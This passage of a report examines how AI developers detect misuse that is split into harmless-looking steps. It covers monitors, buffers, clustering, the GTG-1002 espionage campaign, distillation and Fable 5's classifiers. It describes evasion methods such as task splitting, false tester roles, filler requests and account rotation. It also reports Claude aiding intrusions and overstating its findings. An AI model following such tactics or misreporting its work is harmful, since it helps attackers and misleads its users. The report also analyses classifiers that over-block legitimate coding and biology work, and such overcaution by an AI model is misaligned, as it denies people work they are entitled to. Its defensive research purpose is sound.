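However, the monitor that judged single messages also did well, flagging 78% of attacks, compared with an estimated 17% for guard models on DecompBench. The DecompBench guard models read only the instructions, whereas this monitor read what the agent said and did, which included openly harmful actions such as sending a phishing email. The model that wrote the agent's side of the conversations also had access to the attacker's goal and sometimes acted on it early. The sequential monitors' task was therefore easier than it would have been on DecompBench, where the researchers took more care to make each step look harmless.

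In the table's last column, the right time starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it achieves the attacker's goal. Most of the badly timed flags came too early. An early flag still stops the attack, but it may be based on preparatory steps that an honest user would also take. Many were only slightly early, since starting the window four messages sooner raised the share flagged at the right time by 14 to 27 percentage points.

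The monitors also flagged many conversations in which the agent refused to cooperate with the attack. On most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent declined the first harmful step. A company might want to know about such attempts, but interrupting a conversation the model has already handled safely achieves little.

Sequential monitors need only a prompt, and they don't need a large model. Pramod and colleagues found that monitors reading the whole conversation kept an AUC of at least 0.90 on split tasks with a model of only 2 billion parameters. The expense comes from rereading. If a conversation has $N$ messages of $\ell$ tokens each, a monitor that rereads everything after every message processes:

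$$\ell\,(1 + 2 + \cdots + N) = \ell\,\frac{N(N+1)}{2} \ \text{ tokens}$$

A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after each new message reads 46,500 tokens over 30 messages of 100 tokens each, compared with 3,000 for a monitor that reads each message once. Over 300 messages, it reads about 4.5 million tokens compared with 30,000, or about 150 times as many. A developer can reduce the total by running the monitor less often, for instance only when the agent is about to act.

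An attacker can also disguise the sequence by putting random harmless requests between the steps. Chen and colleagues found that this made their monitors worse at recognising attacks.

### Keeping a buffer of suspicious requests

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tried to deal with both long histories and unrelated requests. They generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept only those that safety-trained models refused, weak models got wrong and several strong models without such refusals answered the same way. This left fifty biology questions and some on cybersecurity, which they split into steps. For comparison, they also split questions from an existing test on similar subjects, which leading models almost always answer.

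Steps from the two sets are hard to tell apart. Llama Guard 3, an earlier version of Meta's guard model, had an AUC of 0.60 on these steps, not much better than chance, and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts based on the same questions. After the researchers trained it on a fifth of the data, its AUC rose to 0.76 for steps and 0.89 for jailbreaks.

Brown and colleagues then tried to classify users instead of single requests. For each user, they kept a buffer of up to 30 requests, the ones that the trained Llama Guard had scored as most harmful. If the buffer held the most recent requests instead, an attacker could push the harmful ones out by sending many harmless ones. Whenever the user sends a new request, a language model reads the buffer and decides whether the requests form a pattern of misuse. If they do, the system blocks the user's later requests.

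Suppose a user sends 400 requests, 12 of which are steps in an attack, spread evenly through the history. The latest 30 requests will contain about one of the 12. Suppose also that the scorer is weak, and only a third of the attack steps score higher than 95% of the harmless requests. About 19 harmless requests and 4 attack steps will then score above that level, and all 23 fit in a 30-request buffer. A classifier is more likely to recognise an attack from four of its steps than from one.

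The benefit depended on the model that read the buffer. For the trained Llama Guard, judging users instead of single requests raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79. For Llama 3 70B, a larger general model, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The system needs one extra model call per request and stores only a few requests per user, so it takes much less compute than rereading the whole history.

An AUC of 0.86 is useful for choosing which accounts a person should review, but too low for blocking people automatically. Mixing in enough harmless requests still raised false positives significantly for every classifier the researchers tried.

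Later work also suggests that choosing which evidence a detector sees matters more than giving it more evidence. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) compared three detectors on a small sample of 26 attacks, which were spread over several sessions and reworded to make them harder to recognise. A detector that kept a small memory of the most surprising messages caught 19, one that judged each session separately caught 14, and one that read the full log caught 13.

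*Magnet* (2026) describes a more structured memory. Experts list capabilities that could contribute to a harmful result, and the system records which of them each session provided. If the list has four capabilities, a session that provided only the first is recorded as 1000, and one that provided only the third as 0010. The system combines these into 1010, meaning the user now has both capabilities. An attacker can't remove anything from this record by sending many harmless requests. But an honest security engineer might also acquire every capability on the list over a year of ordinary work, so the system would need to account for a user's job or how much time had passed.

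### Joining steps across accounts

A buffer for each user fails if the attacker sends each step from a different account, because each buffer then contains only one harmless-looking request.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tried to link such steps without knowing who sent them. They point to a 2025 espionage campaign in which attackers split their work into innocent-looking tasks for Claude. Their monitor relies on the tendency of steps towards the same goal to resemble one another. It converts each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its content, then places it in a cluster with similar conversations from other accounts. An ordinary monitor also gives each conversation a suspicion score.

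The system calls a second language model only if a request looks suspicious in itself or if its cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious conversations. The second model checks whether the most suspicious conversations, read together, form a single attack. Most requests never reach this model, and the extra delay was negligible for about 99% of requests.

The researchers tested the monitor by hiding cyberattacks in harmless coding and web conversations. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of the attack's harmful requests.

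| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.7% |
| 10 | With clustering | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | With clustering | 65.8% | 1.5% |

Clustering caught more attacks at similar false positive rates. At another setting with 100 harmless conversations per attack conversation, it caught 85% of attacks while interrupting 4.3% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor had to interrupt 9% to catch as many. The improvement shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and a real service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations per attack conversation.

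Six red-teamers with full access to the monitor spent two months attacking successive versions. They found ways to delay its review, and also that ambiguous conversations stayed in its memory too long and caused false alarms. The team changed the design in response, but says that a determined attacker can still hide evidence. The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because red-teamers reused variations of the same prompt in different sessions.

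Another way to find related steps is to search a bank of earlier queries. The defence in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) retrieves those that appear to serve the same purpose as the new query, and gives them to a classifier along with it.

These methods do worst when the steps resemble what honest users ask for. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied attackers whose accounts the company can't connect. In the office example, three employees might each ask for one of the three documents. The assistant's log is the same whether or not they later share them. A monitor that has only the log must treat both cases alike, so it will either let the attackers through or block three innocent people.

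Sun and colleagues use this idea to prove a general limit, which they test on 91 tasks. The test included unrelated traffic and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of work that the attacks needed. Monitors were allowed to block at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of the unrelated traffic. None of the ten monitoring policies stopped the attacks within those limits, even though one was given exact information about which piece of work each request would provide. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all had succeeded by the second.

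The more encouraging results from clustering probably reflect easier conditions. Brown and colleagues hid attacks among general coding and web tasks, where related steps towards a cyberattack should stand out. They also accepted more false alarms than Sun and colleagues did. In practice, clustering should work better for attack steps that few honest customers also request than for routine programming.

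A company can improve its chances of catching these attacks by learning more about who is asking. If honest users who make sensitive requests mostly have long-standing accounts, it can be stricter with new ones. Sun and colleagues found that this advantage disappears when attackers can keep trying and learn from which requests the system blocks. They suggest reliably linking identities, making new identities harder to create, or controlling how people can use the answers. Identity checks would make it harder to open many accounts, but would also take away honest users' anonymity.

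### Steps spread over several companies' models

Identity checks at one company don't help if the attacker sends some of the steps elsewhere. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that testing each model separately misses this danger. They combined capable, safety-trained models with weaker models that refuse less, and measured how often each pair could produce working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B succeeded 43% of the time together, while neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone.

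The gain varied with the weaker model. Mistral 7B, a small open model, succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% of the time with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4, rather than security experts, judged the results, and these models are now old. But the pairs generally did better as either model improved, so the danger may have grown since.

In such an attack, the developer of the safety-trained model may find only reasonable requests and reasonable answers in its logs. Some of the missing steps may be in another company's logs. If anyone can download the weaker model, the attacker can run it on their own computer, and no company will have a record of those steps. A sequential monitor, a buffer or a clustering system can connect only the steps it receives.

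Jones and colleagues recommend that developers test their models in combination with others, and keep doing so after release because each new model can make new combinations possible. These tests would help a developer estimate how much its model adds to what an attacker can already do, but they wouldn't identify which users asking harmless programming questions plan to use the answers in an attack.

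## The 2025 espionage campaign and detection across an account

A developer can notice how many requests there are, how fast they arrive and which accounts send them, even when each request looks reasonable. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed sustained activity of this kind, which led it to a group using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes the campaign to the Chinese state.

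### What the attackers did

The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. People chose the targets, and software they had built gave the work to several copies of Claude and kept track of the results between sessions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. According to Anthropic's shorter announcement with the same title, people made perhaps four to six important decisions per hacking campaign, such as whether to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

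Claude also made mistakes. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results.

The attackers hid their purpose by telling Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences, and by splitting the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. The false role explained any step that still looked suspicious, because security companies do carry out this kind of work, often with the same freely available tools. Unlike the attackers, a real tester has the target's permission, but a detector that reads only the request can't check that.

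### How the investigation unfolded

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. It doesn't say which detector flagged the activity or how long the group had been active by then, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second. No person types that fast, but plenty of legitimate software sends requests at that rate, so speed alone would have been weak evidence of an attack.

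Anthropic's investigators then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, using Claude to analyse the data. They banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Some accounts may therefore have stayed active for part of the ten days. Banning the first account stops the attackers using it, but also warns them before investigators have found the others.

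Claude's refusal training failed because Claude accepted the false role. Anthropic doesn't report that any classifier blocked the attack while it was under way. Afterwards, it improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), published that August, had already described a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, although people directed that operation more closely.

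Outsiders can check very little of this account. Anthropic didn't name the victims or publish indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other security teams could use to look for the same attackers in their own records. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work but didn't explain what it counted as a unit of work, so that figure is best read as a rough judgement. The day after publishing its announcement, Anthropic corrected the claim that the attack made thousands of requests per second.

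The claims that matter most for detection are less doubtful than the claim about autonomy. Anthropic had little reason to invent the admission that a false story got its own model to help with real intrusions. Whether Claude did 60% or 90% of the work, the group got past safeguards that checked each request separately.

### From a flag to a ban

To monitor an account, a developer has to keep a record of flags after each conversation ends. One flag can then start a much wider investigation, as Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's staff noticed that the work was intended for a military research institute, investigated further, and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from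 countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

After a flag, the next step is to summarise the account's conversations. If there are 300 conversations of 5,000 tokens each, they total 1.5 million tokens. Summarising each one in 100 tokens would cut the total to 30,000, which a language model can easily read at once. But the summaries may omit parts of a split-up attack, because each part can seem unimportant on its own.

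*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic summarised each account's activity, matched it to a public catalogue of attack techniques, and gave the account a risk score out of 100. The score included up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could help, and up to 30 for actual or potential harm.

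GTG-1002 wouldn't have stood out by the number of techniques it used. The group used 30, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. It stood out because its software linked the techniques into one operation that ran with little supervision. Guru and colleagues gave it the maximum score of 100, but that score includes harm that investigators assessed afterwards, so it doesn't show that the group would have ranked highly in its first week. Anthropic had already banned all 832 accounts in the study, so the study can't show how many honest users would have received high scores.

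Investigators also have to find the attacker's other accounts. The clustering experiments described earlier linked conversations by their content, but a developer can also use information about the accounts themselves, such as their network connections and payment details. Each clue is weak alone. Suppose 10,000 accounts connect through the same commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's location, and 20 of them belong to one attacker. If the developer banned all 10,000, 99.8% of the bans would be mistakes. If 18 of the attacker's accounts also use a nearly identical prompt, and only one in 1,000 of the others does, then 18 of the attacker's accounts and about 10 innocent ones match both clues. That list is reasonable for a person to review but too inaccurate for automatic bans. If the prompt came from a popular coding tool, even more innocent accounts would match.

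Human investigators can also use evidence from outside the developer's logs. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner, and a network of fake political posts in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI. If investigators confirm the misuse, the company can ban the accounts, notify victims and share its findings with other developers or the authorities. When the evidence is less clear, Anthropic can require a user to verify their identity and ban the account if they don't.

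### Blocking a request or investigating an account

Blocking a request during a conversation can prevent harm, but the detector usually has little context. An investigation can cover months of activity, but some of the harm may have happened by then. The UK AI Security Institute's advice to monitor batches of interactions is a compromise, because a batch contains more evidence than a single exchange and a company can review it sooner than a whole account history.

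Some misuse is almost impossible to recognise from one conversation. In April 2026, Anthropic found a Chinese app studio using Claude to run more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and nothing in them revealed that the users believed they were talking to real people. Anthropic also describes an Iranian developer of surveillance software. Claude refused his openly malicious requests nine times out of ten, but its safeguards were less consistent when he divided the work into smaller sessions, as expected from the experiments on split tasks.

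Other attacks happen too fast for an investigation to prevent. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, took about three hours to get from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems. A ten-day investigation would finish too late to help that victim, though it might protect the group's next one.

The table shows how Anthropic found five of the cases in its 2026 report, which covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

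| Case | What led Anthropic to it | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya grant application | A classifier blocked the request | The platform was serving dozens of researchers |
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | A tip from outside researchers | A radio station was broadcasting the content daily |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | An investigation into influence operations | The sites had published at least 8,913 articles, most with little audience |
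| Fake political posts in Kenya | A tip from OpenAI | The posts had appeared on one platform without reaching a real audience |
| Guidance software for rockets in Yemen | An investigation into weapons development | The group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success |

Detection across accounts now covers far more than hacking, and it sometimes works before an operation has done much damage. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf, and found no evidence that anyone had used the system's later stages against real people. But Anthropic's report rarely states both when misuse began and when Anthropic first noticed it, so it doesn't show whether detection has become faster since GTG-1002. Anthropic also selected the most notable cases it caught, and nobody can calculate a detection rate without knowing how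 many it missed.

The trend in Guru and colleagues' data is ambiguous for a similar reason. The share of banned accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from about 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI for riskier work, but acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase.

### Thousands of accounts copying one model

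Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a more capable one. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account.

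A detector that looks for dangerous content is little use here, because most of the requests are for ordinary work such as programming. Anthropic considers the harm to be in who collects the answers and how many they collect. Spreading the requests over many accounts can make each account look unremarkable, as figures from Anthropic's September report show. The last column is a simple average, and some accounts were probably much busier than others.

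| Company | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | about 6 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 day | about 860 |

A limit on each account's use might have slowed Alibaba, but six requests a day is fewer than many ordinary customers send. A developer has to connect the accounts to find a network like Moonshot's. Anthropic says it looks for irregular activity and for signs that accounts belong to the same reseller, then tries to identify the organisation behind them so it can act against all the accounts together. It has also trained classifiers to recognise attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, and it shows users a summary of that reasoning, which is less useful than the full version for training another model.

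These measures haven't stopped the practice. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026, over nine times the February total for three companies. Some of that growth may reflect better detection.

The accusations come from a competitor, and TechInformed reported in February that none of the three companies had responded publicly. OpenAI has provided some support for them. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek, but it was describing its own service. Google also published a threat tracker on distillation in 2026.

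### What monitoring costs other people

The records a company keeps for this kind of monitoring contain the business plans, medical worries and unpublished research of people who have done nothing wrong. An investigator may read some of these records, and so could anyone who steals them.

While investigating the distillation cases, Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. The traffic it examined included passwords, internal company documents and surveillance footage of one targeted person. The customers thought they were using a Chinese model and had never agreed to share anything with Anthropic. The investigation revealed a serious breach of their privacy, but it also let Anthropic's staff see what they had written.

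Some business customers have agreements under which the developer doesn't retain their conversations. This protects confidential work, but it deprives investigators of the evidence they need. The chikungunya platform used such a service to hide what its researchers were asking. A classifier that judges each exchange as it happens matters more for these customers, because it can work without a stored copy. Anthropic argues that developers should offer the most capable biological models only if they can retain some data and verify who is using them.

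People with unusual but legitimate jobs are also more likely to attract attention. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It doesn't claim that the scientists in its biological cases meant harm, but it banned several of their accounts for using Claude from a country it doesn't serve. That location rule is much easier to apply than a judgement about intent, but it applies equally to harmless and dangerous researchers.

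Linking accounts can extend a penalty to more people. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a Russian group that was developing software for armed drones, and eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work. Anthropic says it bans every account it can link to the group involved in a weapons case. This makes it harder for the group to continue, but if a link is wrong, someone loses access because of what a stranger did. Anthropic doesn't report how many accounts it investigated and cleared, or how many bans it reversed.

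Stolen accounts create another problem, because the activity appears to come from the victim. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign using stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude. He mixed his requests with the owners' normal traffic. Cutting off a stolen key stops the attacker, but may also shut down an innocent customer's product.

Persistent attackers can often recover from a ban more easily than ordinary users can. The operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days under new identities, and Claude later helped edit the project's research documents. A propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. A ban also can't undo work that Claude has already finished. A consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, and the system runs on local computers with a different model.

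Some attackers move to a model with weaker safeguards. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu used only Anthropic's less capable models, because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked that work. Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, tried to copy the hacking capabilities of Claude Fable 5, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model.

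## Claude Fable 5 and the cost of a cautious classifier

Zhipu gave up on copying Claude Fable 5's hacking capabilities because of the model's safeguards. Those safeguards also block a lot of legitimate work, because Anthropic deliberately set the model's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. Three days after the release, the US government restricted the model anyway because of a reported way to bypass the classifiers. Anthropic responded by training a classifier that interrupts ordinary programming more often.

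### From release to suspension and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The same day, it gave a small group of vetted organisations Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

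The finding soon reached the White House. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a meeting between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. President Trump approved restrictions soon afterwards. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow and not a full jailbreak. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing before then about a national security threat.

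On Friday 12 June, just after 5 p.m. Eastern Time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that barred it, under export controls, from giving foreign nationals access to either model without government approval. The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

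Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the report. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce", while CyberScoop describes it as an agreement with the Commerce Department to deploy the models with new guardrails.

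### Four categories of request

After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block. The list has four categories. The main difficulty in the middle two is dual use, meaning usefulness for both defence and attack.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Block everything |
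| High-risk dual use | Attempting break-ins to test security, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, writing secure code, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow |

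Some prohibited techniques are also used in ordinary defensive work. For example, security staff regularly practise evading detection to test whether their own systems would detect an attack. Anthropic blocks help with this anyway because it thinks the help would benefit attackers much more than defenders.

Small differences in a request can change its category. Taking malware apart to learn how it works is benign, but debugging it is prohibited. The classifiers therefore have to distinguish an analyst who pastes in a malicious program and asks what it does from a criminal who pastes in the same one and asks why it crashes.

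Requests to find vulnerabilities are even harder to classify, because their category depends on what the model finds. A request for Fable 5 to check a program for security flaws is low-risk if the program contains only a common mistake, but high-risk if it contains a flaw that only a top expert or a Mythos-class model would notice. The request alone doesn't show which case applies, so the classifier has to judge the answer as well. The right category also changes over time, because next year any free model may be able to find a flaw that only Fable 5 can find today.

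The list also leaves out some neighbouring subjects, such as certain kinds of fraud, which Anthropic covers with separate classifiers. It leaves out system prompt disclosure too. Anthropic doesn't try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), because it publishes those instructions itself.

### What a wider safety margin costs

Anthropic blocks some probably harmless requests on purpose as a safety margin, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A request has to look very clearly safe to get an answer.

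Suppose a service receives 10,000 programming and security requests, of which 20 are attacks, and its classifier scores each one from 0 to 1. The developer blocks everything above a threshold. These invented figures show how lowering the threshold might work out:

| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked (of 9,980) | Attacks missed (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 280 | 3 |
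| 0.2 | 980 | 1 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 blocks 12 more harmless requests for each additional attack it stops. That number rises to about 67 at the next step and 350 at the last, because the remaining attacks look more and more like normal work, which is very common.

Whether the last step is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If $p$ is the probability that a request is harmful, $M$ is the harm from answering a harmful request, and $B$ is the harm from blocking a harmless one, a developer should block the request when:

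$$pM > (1-p)B, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{B}{B+M}$$

If answering an attacker does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking an honest user, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Almost all requests near that threshold are harmless, so a developer can be right to block requests even when it knows that most of its blocks are mistakes.

A wide margin makes less sense when an attacker can get the same help from a free model, because $M$ is only the extra harm that the protected model makes possible. In that case $M$ might be only 10 times $B$, and by the formula the developer should allow requests with up to about a 9% chance of being harmful. The argument over the Amazon report was mostly about the size of $M$.

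A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a jailbreak lowers the classifier's score by 0.3. An openly harmful request that would have scored 0.9 now scores 0.6, so it gets past a threshold of 0.8 but not one of 0.2. At the lower threshold, the jailbreak only works on requests that would have scored 0.5 or less, most of which are harmless. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, as distinct from a universal jailbreak or a narrow harmful one, which obtains one specific kind of dangerous help. On 30 June, Anthropic said that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then was minor.

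### How dangerous the bypass was

Anthropic bases that view of the Amazon report on a comparison with weaker models. It says many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. It also says every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration. If so, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new in the cases Amazon reported.

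However, the comparison doesn't show whether the bypass would have helped someone find the rare flaws that other models miss. Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, reviewed the report and described the test in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. The researchers had used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities, and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. That is a reasonable way to test whether safeguards work, but the weaker models' success shows that these flaws were fairly easy to find. Testing the same bypass on much harder code would have been more informative.

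Moussouris opposed the restrictions. She found the bypass easy to use but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it (Kahn, 2026). She also says the researchers needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into working test scripts. Willison agrees with her that the ban was absurd, because coding models are supposed to fix bugs and security flaws are the most important bugs to fix. This is a good argument for letting models handle known or simple flaws, but it is weaker for flaws that only one model can find, because an attacker who finds one first can use it before anyone fixes it.

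Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic told officials other available models could easily do the same, but the officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Fortune's account doesn't include the tests behind the officials' judgement, so outsiders can't weigh it against Anthropic's.

### Which claims rest on Anthropic alone

The comparison with weaker models comes from Anthropic, which had a strong commercial reason to want the controls lifted. Other researchers could repeat the comparison if they had the code and the prompts. Moussouris's opinion is independent, but she read the report because Anthropic shared it with her.

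Anthropic also claims that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers one technique that the classifier was trained to stop, and Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it made or how much they varied. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop a new bypass. Likewise, most of the injections written for its predecessor failed against Google's Gemini 2.5, but new ones succeeded.

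Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". Tom's Hardware also reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted, but the description of its verdict comes from Anthropic. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, it's harder to understand why the department restricted the model. CAISI may have reached its view only during the two weeks of testing that followed the order.

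*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a July announcement by the nonprofit FAR.AI, provides better independent evidence about universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI tested four models against combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques, trying 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each model. It called an attack universal if the attack succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as biology or cybersecurity.

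| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,200 |

This supports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 is unusually hard to jailbreak, but FAR.AI describes its test as a minimum standard, so someone with a new technique might still succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well in the test, yet AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks.

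A search for jailbreaks also can't measure how many honest requests a model blocks. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and Anthropic relaxed this only after FAR.AI published its results. A model that hardly answers questions about a subject is much easier to defend against attacks on that subject.

### What happened to users' requests

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to a less capable Claude model instead of refusing outright. That model was Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 returned in July. The fallback makes false positives much less harmful, because a user with a simple bug will probably get a good answer from either model. In the formula above, it lowers $B$, which justifies a wider margin than an outright refusal would.

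Anthropic said that Opus 4.8, the fallback model, was among the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, a user whose request is blocked may get much the same help from Opus 4.8, unless its own safeguards prevent it. The retrained classifier would then prevent little harm in the cases Amazon reported, although it might matter for harder ones.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags programmers' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, both of which its own list calls benign. The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also drew attention to this warning. Anthropic gives a figure for the classifier's benefit but not for the increase in harmless requests flagged.

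Programmers would notice even a small false positive rate, because a coding agent makes so many requests. If an agent made 300 requests in a day and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 in 200, the chance of at least one fallback that day would be about 78%, assuming the errors were independent. In practice, programmers who maintain software such as login systems or encryption would run into the classifier all the time, while some others would rarely notice it.

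According to TechDefused, a technology site, Anthropic's original policy was to have the safeguards degrade the model's answers without telling users, and it began telling them after a backlash. In a June post, Anthropic promises to notify users whenever it blocks a request to Fable 5.

Hiding a safeguard has some security value, because an adaptive attacker learns from each visible block which wording to avoid. But a programmer who unknowingly gets a weaker model's answer may trust it too much, or waste time working out why the model has become worse. Users also can't report false positives they don't know about, and Anthropic relies partly on their feedback to correct the classifiers. Since a skilled attacker could probably notice a drop in quality anyway, telling users seems clearly better.

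### Relaxing the biology classifier

The same problem was worse for biology users. Anthropic had judged that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere, so it launched the model with a very broad biology classifier. It expected many false positives, but says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

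Much legitimate biology research resembles dangerous work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. It also mentions captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

On 7 August Anthropic announced a retrained classifier. The company had rewritten the policy to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and outside experts to comment, and generated new training data from the revised version. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users should now get Fable 5's own answers to most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, and clinicians should get more help with their work.

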